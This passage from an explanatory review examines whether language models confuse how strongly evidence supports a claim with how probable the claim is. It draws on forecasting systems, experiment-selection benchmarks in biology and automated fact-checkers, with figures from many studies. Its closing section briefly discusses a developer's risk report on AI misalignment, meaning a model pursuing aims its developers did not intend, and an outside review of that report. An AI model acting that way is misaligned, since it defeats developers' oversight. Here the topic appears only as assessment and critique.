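where α is usually between 0 and 1. Its main purpose is to offset the double counting of reports that depend on one another. Three reports with a ratio of 3 each would raise a prior of 10% to 75%, but with α at 0.35 they raise it only to 26%, about as much as a single report should. The best value of α was 0.35 in the most accurate version and lower in several others. In one version it was zero, so the best thing to do with the model's ratings was to ignore them.

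Tempering reduces the confusion's effect on the forecast but can't reverse it. In the example with a prior of 10% and a ratio of 3, a model that returns posterior odds still lowers the forecast, to 7% with tempering instead of 3.6% without it.

Murphy then replayed the same search results for 80 questions through each method. The forecasts had an average squared error of 0.136 using the prior alone and 0.117 using the best version with typicality ratings. But a system in which the model kept a written summary of the evidence and stated a new probability after each search reached 0.088. The ratings method did worse than this even though its α was chosen on the same 80 questions, which should have lowered its error. The ratings came from Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model than the Gemini 3.1 Pro used for the main results, and that may account for some of the gap.

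### One item at a time

*LEAP*, by Yufei Chen, Yiran Zhao and colleagues, has the most elaborate defenses against the confusion. It uses a separate call for each piece of evidence and hides the running forecast from the model in those calls. The prompt also explains that the model should give likelihoods, not posterior probabilities.

The model mostly doesn't supply the numbers either. When several answers to a question may be true, it labels how the item of evidence bears on each one, and a fixed table converts the labels into probabilities. Strong support means the item would have an 85% chance of appearing if the answer is true and a 15% chance if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 5.7. Strong opposition reverses the two probabilities, and irrelevant items get a ratio of about 1.

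The system repeats each call up to ten times and takes the median. If the answers differ in direction or size, it shrinks the ratio toward 1. It then caps the ratio according to the kind of evidence, at about 20 for a direct report of the result and about 200 when a program has checked the answer. When several items share a source, it keeps only one.

The baseline was the same model reading all the evidence at once and stating its forecast. These are the results on multiple-choice tasks, where lower error is better.

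| Model | Accuracy, asked outright | Accuracy, LEAP | Squared error, asked outright | Squared error, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.4% | 64.1% | 0.231 | 0.237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.7% | 65.4% | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.3% | 61.0% | 0.264 | 0.252 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.7% | 68.7% | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 63.1% | 71.3% | 0.297 | 0.192 |

Accuracy rose by 2 to 8 percentage points. The squared error fell clearly for two of the five models and barely changed for the others.

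LEAP has an explicit prior and the baseline does not, so the gain might have come entirely from the prior rather than from how the model judged the evidence. To check, the designers gave the baseline the same prior on a subset of 60 tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, and its error fell from 0.269 to 0.251. LEAP without the repeated calls reached 0.222 using slightly fewer tokens, and the full system reached 0.206, so the prior explains some of the improvement but not most of it. Without the prior, LEAP's error rose to 0.281, worse than asking the model outright, as one would expect of a system that adds up support with no starting probability.

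None of this measures whether the prior influenced the models' likelihood judgments. Hiding the other evidence and the running forecast removes two ways it could do so, but the model still has its own opinion about whether an event is plausible. If that opinion makes it label a supporting article as opposing, the table and the caps limit the size of the resulting update, but the update still goes in the wrong direction. More than half of the full set of 347 tasks were fact-finding questions that the designers had rewritten as multiple choice, rather than forecasts. In the 60-task subset, though, the gain on forecasting questions was about as large as on the other questions.

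### A better prior

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, put more effort into the prior. To forecast whether a share price will end the week above some level, their system fetches the current price and recent volatility and calculates a base probability from a standard statistical model. The language model then looks for developments the statistical model leaves out, such as a ceasefire, and assigns each a likelihood ratio.

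With GPT-5.4, this produced a lower average squared error than having an agent search and then state a probability. The error fell from 0.134 to 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and from 0.103 to 0.087 on questions from its competitor Kalshi. Both errors were lower than those of the markets' own prices at the time of the forecast. Much of the improvement came from the base probability, before any news entered the calculation. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone had an error of 0.098, and the likelihood ratios reduced it only to 0.094.

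Because the system records every ratio, Cao and colleagues were able to grade them with another model after the events. On questions about share prices, 73% of the ratios pointed in the right direction and 66% were about the right size. Overstated ratios were considerably more common than understated ones. The 73% figure is respectable because even a correct likelihood ratio can point away from the eventual outcome. Starting from even odds, a correct ratio of 1.5 will do so 40% of the time.

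It is also much better than what Murphy reported, which was that the ratios often had the wrong sign. However, GPT-5.4 had already calculated the base probability when it chose the ratios, so that probability could easily have influenced them. The prompts, models and questions all differed, so the improvement can't safely be credited to any one of them. The headline figures also don't separate likely events from unlikely ones, so they can't show whether the overstatement is a plausibility effect or a general tendency to overreact.

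### How far forecasts move after news

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) reports the opposite problem, that models hardly respond to news. Its test, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs, each made up of a question and a news item. The questions come from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, and each had at least 100 human forecasts. Six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters rated the probability of the event from 1 to 10, once without the news and once with it. The paper compared the change in each model's rating with the change in the average human forecast over the same period.

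The models' ratings moved in the same direction as the crowd's, or stayed the same when the crowd's did, in only 22% to 35% of cases. The size of the change differed from the crowd's by 15 or 16 points (root-mean-square). The two larger reasoning models did slightly worse when shown every earlier news item as well as the latest one.

The squared difference is the same whether a model moves too little or too much, so it can't by itself show that the models are heavily underresponsive, as Yuan and colleagues describe them. The rating scale is also a problem, because adjacent ratings are about ten points apart, while any movement by the crowd counted, however small. If a headline moved the crowd from 60% to 63%, a model had to either keep its rating and get the direction wrong or move to the next rating and get the size wrong. The researchers matched articles to forecasts through readers' comments,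 so the crowd may sometimes have been reacting to something other than the article.

In one variation, they asked the models directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. Agreement with the crowd rose from 34% to 49% for the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 35% to 47% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The direct question measures support, while the original method infers it by subtracting one posterior from another. So these models may be able to identify which way an article points even when their two probabilities don't reflect it. But subtracting two rough ratings would lose information even if the models weren't confused, and the larger models tended to answer "not at all", which is a good guess when the crowd rarely moves.

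These models were small, so their results are weak evidence about the best current ones. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays past news to agents in chronological order, reports that GPT-5.5's forecasts moved closely with Polymarket prices and sometimes ahead of them. Some other agents stayed too close to their first predictions.

### Which number should a system ask for?

The best argument for asking only for the final probability is that developers can eventually compare these forecasts with outcomes, and correct or train the model if its calibration is off. Nobody learns the true likelihood ratio of a newspaper article about one election, so a model's estimate of it can't be checked in the same way.

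A model that reads all the evidence together can also take into account how one piece changes the meaning of another. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent that had to forecast whether a price would reach $188 in a given week. It found a reported high of $189.33 and put the probability at 98%. It then found that only prices after the market's creation counted. The high might have come before that, so its final forecast was 45%. A system that had already assigned the first report a large ratio in isolation would have had no natural way to revise it. In one of Murphy's examples, the forecast for an event that didn't happen fell from 65% to 28% at the last step without any new evidence, because the model had finally combined two facts it already had.

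But an agent can score well even if it judges evidence badly. In another case from *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, an agent gave a 4% chance that a television episode would include the word "leprechaun", then saw that Polymarket's price was high and raised its forecast to 94%. The forecast was right, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how the agent would weigh evidence on a question with no market.

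Asking for the posterior doesn't prevent the confusion either, but only changes which form of it does harm. A model that neglects base rates will turn a prior of 10% and a ratio of 3 into a forecast of 75% instead of 25%, and the user will see only the final number, with no sign of where the error arose. With a separate ratio for each piece of evidence, the user can remove one and recalculate. LEAP gave Georgia, the eventual winner, an 80% chance of winning a European rugby championship. The official tournament page accounted for 36 percentage points of that forecast, so anyone who doubted it would have known to check that page.

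Courts have faced a similar choice. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* mentions a proposal that experts should avoid misunderstandings by stating how probable the defense's account is, instead of how probable the evidence would be if that account were true. But the expert would then have to supply a prior, which is the jury's job. A forecasting system has no jury, so that objection mostly doesn't apply, and the choice depends on which method works better.

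Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for keeping Bayesian updating in a controller outside the language model, with tempering and regular correction against outcomes. They concede there is little evidence that systems perform worse without such a controller. In this section's results, forecasts from separate ratios were better than those from a model that read everything once and answered, but worse than those from a model that revised a written summary as it went. Murphy cites a test by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues of 38 prompts, in which those telling the model to reason like a Bayesian made forecasts worse.

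The case for the final probability is weaker than it looks in one respect, because outcomes can grade likelihood ratios in bulk. Take many resolved questions with a calibrated prior and one news item each, and fit a logistic regression of the form

log-odds of the event = a + g × prior log-odds + h × stated weight of evidence

If the model's ratios are correct, g and h are both 1. If 30% of the prior has leaked into the ratios, g falls to 0.7. If the model has been returning posterior odds, g is 0, because its "ratios" already include the whole prior. The fitted coefficients would also correct the forecasts, which tempering cannot do because it has a single parameter for both faults. Systems that record their priors and ratios already collect most of the data needed to fit the coefficients.

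A developer who can't wait for outcomes can use the crossed design from the section on testing, which gives the model the same article and background facts but different stated priors. If the model's ratio changes with the prior, the system should not multiply by that ratio.

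## Can research assistants judge what a result is worth?

Forecasters often need only the probability of an event. Scientists use the probability of a hypothesis to help decide what to believe, but to choose the next experiment, they also need to judge how strongly each possible result would support or undermine the hypothesis. Research systems built on language models now make both decisions, sometimes hundreds of times in a row, so misjudging one result can affect which results they collect afterwards.

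### What an experiment is worth in advance

Nobody can choose an experiment by how much it should raise the probability of a hypothesis, because for a sound reasoner the expected rise is always zero. Experiments differ in how far they are likely to move the probability in either direction. The usual measure is expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley:

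expected information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the result

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a hypothesis with probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which is 1 bit at p = 50% and falls to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%.

Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 50%, and an experiment gives the right answer 90% of the time whether or not the hypothesis is true. The result will move the probability to 90% or 10%. Either way 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. An experiment that is right only 60% of the time has an expected gain of 0.03 bits.

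If the hypothesis has a prior probability of 95%, the better experiment has an expected information gain of only 0.12 bits, although its likelihood ratios are still 9 and 1/9. Choosing experiments well therefore requires both a good prior and a good judgment of the evidence.

Expected information gain is also the average support that a result will give the true answer, if support is measured by log(posterior/prior). This follows from a formula in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026). In the example that starts at 50%, the probability of the true answer rises to 90% nine times in ten and falls to 10% once in ten, so the average is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, which is again 0.53.

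An informative experiment can still be useless for a decision. When the prior is 95%, even an unfavorable result from the better experiment leaves the hypothesis 68% likely. A company that will develop a drug as long as its chance of working is above 50% would go ahead whatever the result. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) defines the value of information as the expected benefit of seeing the result before deciding, which is zero in this case.

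### 96,000 hypotheses from real experiments

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, by Conor Igoe, Gabriel Grand and colleagues, introduced a test called EDB-Bio. It has 96,000 hypotheses for training models and another 6,000 for testing them, split equally among three areas of biology:

- whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells (from a dataset called Tahoe-100M)
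- whether a line of cancer cells needs a gene in order to grow (from DepMap)
- whether a genetic variant raises or lowers a human trait (from a catalog of genome-wide association studies, or GWAS).

A real experiment, hidden from the model, determines whether each hypothesis counts as supported. The model sees other results, one more in each new prompt up to a total of 16, and each time gives the probability that the hidden experiment supports the hypothesis. Some of these results are closely related to the hypothesis, such as the same drug's effect on the same gene in other cells, and others are deliberately irrelevant.

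One hypothesis was that belumosudil, a drug for graft-versus-host disease, lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a colorectal cancer cell line. Two of the seven results showed the drug raising the gene's activity in other cell lines, and the remaining five showed no significant effect. A model trained for the task gave the hypothesis a 20% probability. In the hidden experiment, the drug raised the gene's activity.

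Igoe and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. They also used proper scoring rules to train three versions of Qwen3, which they call Ibis0. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Squared error is proper. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, answering 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% and 0.30 for answering 100%. Absolute error is not proper. For the same claim, answering 70% gives an expected absolute error of 0.42 and answering 100% gives 0.30, so training on absolute error would teach a model to exaggerate.

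Two versions of Ibis0 state a probability in text, one after reasoning and one without. Their training rewarded low squared error. The third version is a classifier, which outputs a single number instead of text. Its training used a logarithmic score, which is also a proper scoring rule.

### Good rankings and poor probabilities

The first column of results below shows how often a model gave a supported hypothesis a higher probability than an unsupported one. The last column shows the squared error after Igoe and colleagues rescaled each model's log-odds to fit known outcomes.

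| Model | Correct ranking | Squared error | Squared error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50% | 0.250 | – |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 66% | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 73% | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 77% | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 82% | 0.177 | 0.171 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked hypotheses much better than chance, but answering 50% every time would have given a lower squared error than either model achieved. Their probabilities were mostly too low.

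This may reflect their priors more than how they judge evidence. Only about 9% of the measurements in Tahoe are significant, and in about 10% of the gene and cell pairs in DepMap, the cells need the gene. But half of the hypotheses in the test are supported, and the standard prompt didn't include this. Someone who knew only the real rate in Tahoe would answer 9% every time and get a squared error of 0.42.

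The results for each area fit this explanation. Claude Opus 5 had errors of 0.338 on Tahoe and 0.292 on DepMap, where positive results are rare in the source data. On GWAS, where the catalog contains almost only positive results, its error was 0.202, clearly better than always answering 50%. Rescaling also removed most of the gap between the two commercial models and Ibis0. But when the researchers told models to start from 50%, calibration improved only modestly and the rankings got worse.

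### Are the updates the right size?

To separate a model's use of evidence from its prior, Igoe and colleagues measured the weight the model gave each result as the change in its log-odds after that result. They then compared these weights with what turned out to be true.

Suppose a model assigns many hypotheses a probability of 50%. After the next result, it raises some of them to 80%, which multiplies their odds by 4, and leaves the others at 50%. If the updates are the right size, the odds of being supported are four times as high in the first group as in the second. If the odds are only twice as high, the model moved twice as far as it should have on the log scale, and the slope is 0.5. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, a slope below 1 means the model overreacts, and a slope above 1 means it underreacts.

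The slope resembles the coefficient h in the regression proposed for forecasting systems, except that the researchers controlled for the prior by comparing updates that started from similar beliefs. They report no equivalent of g, so the slope can't show whether a model neglects its prior.

Every model overreacted. The slope for Qwen3 without reasoning was 0.13, which means that when it multiplied the odds of a hypothesis by 10, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only 1.3. The slope was 0.41 for the Ibis0 classifier (a factor of 2.6) and 0.89 for the Ibis0 version that states a probability without reasoning (a factor of 7.8). The slopes for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were between 0.13 and 0.89.

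Part of this overreaction may be sampling noise. Each stated probability in this analysis came from a single sampled answer, and random variation between answers makes a model's updates look larger than the outcomes justify. The classifier gives the same number every time, so this noise can't explain its slope of 0.41. The model with a slope of 0.89 gave exactly the same probability before and after 68% of the results, and the analysis leaves those cases out. A model that ignored many useful results but updated correctly on the rest could still have a slope of 1.

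On average, all the models raised their estimates after supporting results and lowered them after opposing ones. But large updates didn't always produce a large overall gain, because a model can overreact to single results in ways that partly cancel out. After 16 results, Claude Opus 5 had multiplied the odds of the correct answer by only about 1.4 on average, the smallest gain of any model.

### How good probabilities can hide bad updates

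The classifier had the best rankings and the lowest squared error, but its updates were much too large. Its training scored only the final probability it gave for each set of results, so it could score well without making each update the right size.

Suppose a useful result should raise the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 60%, and an irrelevant result should then leave it there. A model that goes from 50% to 80% and then back to 60% ends at the right probability, but it treated the first result as having a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of 1.5, and the irrelevant result as evidence against the hypothesis. A scientist who asked it which of the two results mattered would get a bad answer.

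Some of the classifier's accuracy didn't come from the evidence. On GWAS, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% with no results, and 16 results added only 5 points. Igoe and colleagues attribute the high starting point to nearby genetic variants that people tend to inherit together, which makes related hypotheses in the data resemble one another. In addition, 53% of the GWAS test measurements had appeared in training as evidence for other hypotheses, but removing those cases changed the average scores very little.

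In another test, the researchers showed models a supporting result, an invented copy of it with the effect reversed, and both together. The weights of the two single results should usually add up to the weight of the pair. The discrepancy changed the odds by an average factor of 2.6 for the classifier, 1.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifier was therefore the least consistent of the three, although it gave the best probabilities. But two results that flatly contradict each other about the same drug and the same cells suggest that one of the experiments went wrong, and a reader might reasonably discount both instead of adding their weights.

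Training on some areas of biology helped only partly with others. When the researchers left one area out of the classifier's training, it kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration on that area, but almost none of the improvement in telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. Since all three areas have the same even split, much of what carried over may be a tendency to start near 50%, which would be too high in a laboratory where one hypothesis in ten is true. The researchers also trained only one family of models, at one size. The models read structured summaries of results, whereas judging a published paper takes other skills, such as noticing a poor control group.

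### Choosing the next experiment

Igoe and colleagues gave each system 16 possible experiments for each of 1,536 hypotheses. The results were hidden, and the system chose one experiment at a time. The simplest method was to ask a model which result would most change its belief.

The alternative was to calculate expected information gain. For each candidate experiment, the Ibis0 classifier estimates how likely a positive result is. A second model, trained on real results, writes a plausible positive result and a negative one. The classifier then estimates the probability of the main hypothesis given each invented result, and a program calculates how much uncertainty would remain on average.

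The first experiment chosen this way reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits, about 2.5 times the 0.062 bits achieved by the best model that named its choice directly. A random choice reduced it by 0.023 bits. The non-reasoning version of Ibis0 did no better than the other models when asked to choose directly, so the gain came from carrying out the calculation. The advantage was largest for GWAS and DepMap, while on Tahoe the best methods of both kinds were statistically tied.

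The figure of 2.5 probably overstates the practical benefit. The researchers measured the information gained with the same classifier that chose the experiments. This scores every method the same way, but it favors experiments that shift this classifier's probabilities, and the classifier overreacts to evidence. With a slope of 0.41, it would treat a result with a likelihood ratio of 2.6 as if the ratio were 10. If an experiment would either multiply or divide the odds by 2.6, starting from a probability of 50%, the classifier would calculate a gain of 0.56 bits when the real gain is 0.15.

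The probability assigned to the correct answer is a better measure. By that measure, the calculated choices needed roughly 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random ones to reach a given level, but they did only slightly better than Claude Opus 5's choices.

A model that exaggerated all evidence equally would often still choose the right experiment, because the most informative one would still look the most informative. Uneven errors do more damage. Igoe and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 gave unusually high weight to summaries of a drug's overall effect on a cell line, which biologists had ranked below measurements of the gene in question. A model that does this would tend to request the wrong kind of data. The researchers point out that the biologists' ranking could also be wrong.

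Other systems also leave the choice to a calculation. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026), language models propose theories, and the system uses expected information gain to pick the experiments that would best distinguish the theories and estimate their parameters. In *BayesEvolve*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned past results into explicit predictions of how good each new candidate would be, with uncertainties. Their system needed fewer trials than systems that gave the language model a record of earlier attempts, although they tested it only on artificial optimization problems.

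### Searching for surprises

EDB-Bio supplies the hypotheses, whereas the system of language models in *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) gets only a dataset and has to propose its own. It writes and runs code to test each hypothesis, then measures how much the result changed its belief. It runs more follow-ups to the hypotheses that changed its belief most, while still trying some branches it has explored less.

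To measure belief, the original system asks GPT-4o 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the test result and then with it. If k₁ of the first n answers and k₂ of the second n are "true", then

belief before = (1 + k₁)/(2 + n)

belief after = (1 + k₁ + k₂)/(2 + 2n)

The first line is the formula used earlier for coin tosses, with answers in place of tosses. Each set of answers also gives a full distribution of possible beliefs, and the system measures the distance between the two distributions, called Bayesian surprise. The system counts a result as surprising only if the average belief crosses 50%. Expected information gain is the average Bayesian surprise one should expect before running an experiment.

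Agarwal and colleagues let the system test 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets, in fields such as biology and economics. It found 5% to 29% more results that counted as surprising than other search methods did. In a survey, people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field also found 67% of these results surprising. When the system instead searched for results that the model called interesting, useful or surprising, they found 11% to 21% of them surprising.

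That agreement is encouraging, but it is mostly about priors. Survey respondents said how far they believed each hypothesis and whether it was useful or interesting, but not how strong the evidence was. A finding can surprise both the model and the experts because it is a fluke.

### Averaging the prior with the answer

In a February 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues explained why they combine the two sets of answers instead of using only the second. GPT-4o initially gave "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" a probability of 96%. After reading 25 statements for the claim and 25 against it, it gave 51%. If the statements cancelled out, the answer should have stayed at 96%, so this looks like extreme base-rate neglect. But this is only one example, and 25 good arguments against such a claim might reasonably lower its probability.

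Combining the answers gives 74%, roughly the average of 96% and 51%. Averaging isn't Bayes' rule, but the two can agree on which results raise a claim above 50%. Suppose a model's second answer doesn't depend on its prior p at all, only on the likelihood ratio L, and equals L/(1 + L). For a claim that starts below 50%, the average of p and this answer is above 50% exactly when L is greater than (1 − p)/p, which is also when the posterior under Bayes' rule is above 50%. In that case, the system counts the right results as surprising.

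It goes wrong if the model updates correctly, because the second answer then already includes the prior, and averaging counts the prior again. Take a claim with a prior of 10% and a result with a likelihood ratio of 27:

| | Model's second answer | Belief after averaging | Counts as a surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ignores its prior | 96% | 53% | Yes |
| Model follows Bayes' rule | 75% | 42% | No |

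The correct posterior is 75%, so the result should count. With the model that follows Bayes' rule, the system would count a result only if its likelihood ratio were above 81, instead of 9. Replacing GPT-4o with a model that reasons better could therefore make the system miss real discoveries.

The update also added a setting called "evidence weight", which controls how much the second set of answers counts. Changing it works like changing the number of answers, so the setting is closer to an amount of evidence than to the weight of evidence. The researcher uses it to decide, partly by hand, how much each result matters.

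### What misjudged support does to a search

Any search that rewards large changes in belief will also reward errors that produce them. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 40% and a test gives a result with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The probability should rise to 44%, which is too small a change to follow up. A model that overreacts as much as untrained Qwen3 did on EDB-Bio would raise it to 73% and count the result as a discovery. Because the search keeps only the largest changes out of hundreds, it will keep many of the cases where the model overreacted most.

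A plausibility effect would instead make a search miss discoveries, because the model would underrate strong evidence for unlikely hypotheses. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 5% and a result has a likelihood ratio of 27, which should raise it to 59%. If the model also counts 30% of the prior log-odds as part of the evidence, the probability rises only to 37%, and the search moves on to other hypotheses. In Yang's study, agents changed their analysis when the data seemed to show that a vaccine caused cancer, which suggests that the effect could arise while the model is writing the code, before anyone measures its belief.

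A misjudged article in a forecasting system spoils one forecast, but when a research assistant misjudges a result, the error also determines which tests come next. The assistant runs a series of follow-ups on a result it wrongly rates as surprising and none on a surprising result it misses, so running the search for longer won't necessarily correct the mistake.

A search can also go wrong by using an outdated prior. AutoDiscovery compared each result with the model's beliefs from before the search began, even if earlier tests had already made that result likely. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) asked experts about hypotheses that the system had rated as surprising. The experts judged that earlier findings already largely implied 30% of the 44 neuroscience hypotheses and 25% of the 32 in social science, though both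 samples were small.

When the researchers then showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior, the number of surprises fell by about 37%. Rewarding the search for these updated surprises alone did not change how many it found. It found about 31% more only after the researchers also removed near-duplicates, favored hypotheses unlike earlier ones, and skipped any whose prior had moved by more than 20 points after the model saw earlier findings.

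The last of these rules depends on the model judging support well. It assumes that if earlier findings changed the model's assessment of a hypothesis, they have probably settled most of the question. A model that changes its assessment too much in response to loosely related findings would skip hypotheses that are still open, and since the system never tests them, its results would not reveal the mistake.

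## What does the confusion do to the oversight of contested claims?

Fact-checkers and safety reviewers usually have to work with the evidence that exists, whereas a research assistant that misjudges a result can run another test. Most people who rely on the reviewers' reports never see the evidence. If a report doesn't separate how much evidence supports a claim from how probable the claim is, its readers may be unable to work out either one.

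### One good study of an improbable claim

Suppose some people believe that a common food coloring causes migraines, and earlier trials of similar colorings make this only 1% probable. A sound new study finds a link. Studies like this one find a link 50% of the time if the coloring causes migraines and 10% of the time if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 5. The study therefore raises the odds from 1:99 to 5:99, and the probability from 1% to about 5%.

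A model might falsely tell a user that there is no evidence for the claim. This kind of mistake can come from judging evidence by how improbable its conclusion is. The harm grows if later studies get the same answer. Two independent studies like this one would make the claim 20% probable, three 56%, and four 86%, but a user who was told "there is no evidence" after each study would never have a reason to reconsider.

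The model might instead answer that studies show the coloring causes migraines. This is base-rate neglect, and it would lead the user to believe a claim that is 95% likely to be false.

A better report would give the prior, the support and the posterior separately: "Before this study, the claim had about a 1% chance of being true, because trials of similar colorings found nothing. The study is sound and makes the odds five times as high. The chance is now about 5%."

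Readers who disagree with the 1% prior can still use the study, which would move someone who started at 20% to 56% and someone who started at 0.1% to 0.5%. People on opposite sides of a contested claim often disagree mostly about the prior, and if a report gives only the posterior, they have to accept the writer's prior along with the study. The numbers will often be rough guesses, but even "unlikely beforehand, fairly good evidence, still unlikely" separates the prior, the evidence and the posterior.

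### What "supported" and "refuted" mean

Automated fact-checkers usually give each claim a single label. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) lists the labels in several collections of claims that researchers use to test these fact-checkers. AVeriTeC's labels include "supported", "refuted" and "not enough info", which seem to describe the evidence, while LIAR's labels range from "pants on fire" to "true" and describe the claim itself. PubHealth, a collection of health claims, uses "true" and "false" but also "unproven".

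None of the AVeriTeC labels fits the food coloring claim. "Supported" is correct about the study, but many readers would take it to mean "true". "Not enough info" is less misleading, but a claim nobody had studied would get the same label.

Developers also disagree about how to label a claim when a search finds no evidence for it. The instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reserve "supported" for claims that the cited passages fully establish and use "not enough information" when evidence is missing. *ClaimCheck* (2025) labels a claim "refuted" if no credible source supports it. *LLMpedia* (2026) always labels a claim "insufficient", never "refuted", when the sources don't address it. Its stated reason is that a judge without this rule mistakes missing evidence for contradiction and overcounts false claims.

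How much silence counts against a claim depends on how likely a source would be if the claim were true. If a search finds a credible source with probability s when the claim is true and f when it is false, then

likelihood ratio of finding nothing = (1 − s)/(1 − f)

Suppose f is zero. If a president had resigned yesterday, a search would almost certainly find a report, so s might be 99% and the ratio for finding nothing would be 0.01. If a village shop had changed owners in 1974, s might be 2% and the ratio would be 0.98. *ClaimCheck*'s rule gives a sensible answer for the president, and *LLMpedia*'s rule does for the shop. But under *ClaimCheck*'s rule, a reader who sees "refuted" can't tell whether a source contradicted the claim or the search found nothing.

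Research on truthfulness in models also blurs the terms for evidence and probability. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge gives it "sufficient support", defined as a probability above some threshold, so "support" there means the posterior probability. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) counts a claim as factual if a Wikipedia page implies it, and acknowledges that some correct claims will fail this test.

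### When the evidence contradicts what a model knows

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested how seven models choose between "support" and "refute" when the evidence conflicts with what they already believe. They first asked each model about thousands of claims, several times each, without giving it any evidence. They called a model confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time.

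They showed the model false evidence if it was right and the real evidence if it was wrong. GPT-4o had produced the false evidence by changing names or meanings in the real evidence. The table covers claims the models were confident about.

| Model | Stayed right after false evidence | Corrected itself after real evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% |
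| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 31% |

A model that always followed the evidence would score 0% and 100%, and one that always followed its prior would score 100% and 0%. Either way, the two figures add up to 100. Only DeepSeek-V3's sum is clearly higher. For GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, the sum is below 70 because false evidence changed their verdicts much more often than real evidence did. However, the two columns cover different claims, and models may be confidently wrong mostly about claims for which the real evidence is indirect. Mistral-7B's figures are less informative because it was confident about only 6% of the claims.

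A confident belief should be harder to change than an uncertain one, and DeepSeek-V3 followed this pattern. It corrected 67% of its wrong answers when it had been unsure, compared with 41% when it had been confident.

This test grades the label as a statement about whether the claim is true. A model therefore loses a point if it correctly reports that a forged article contradicts a true claim. A low score in the first column could mean that the model trusted the forgery too much, or just that it understood "refute" as a description of the article. Asking separately what the article shows and whether the claim is true would distinguish these explanations.

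Telling a model to judge only the evidence doesn't necessarily make it do so. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) compares models' internal activity under two instructions, one to check a claim strictly against a document and the other to check it from general knowledge. As the researchers removed evidence from the document, activity under the first instruction drifted toward activity under the second. Special training reduced the drift. Two models were closest to the general-knowledge pattern on Climate-FEVER, a collection of claims about climate change. This is consistent with a plausibility effect, although similar activity doesn't prove that the models' verdicts changed for that reason.

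A model's opinion can also affect which evidence a fact-checker finds. One system has a model write imaginary documents about a claim and then searches for real text that resembles them. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, asked Llama 3.1 to write documents for, against and neutral toward each claim. About half of the evidence the system retrieved was unique to each version. Llama 3.1 sometimes refused to write in favor of a claim it judged false, even though the best case for a false claim is still worth searching for. The final verdicts hardly changed, so the bias may have done little harm.

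### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the case for it

AI safety reviewers also have to separate a conclusion from the evidence for it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this judgment for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

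Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

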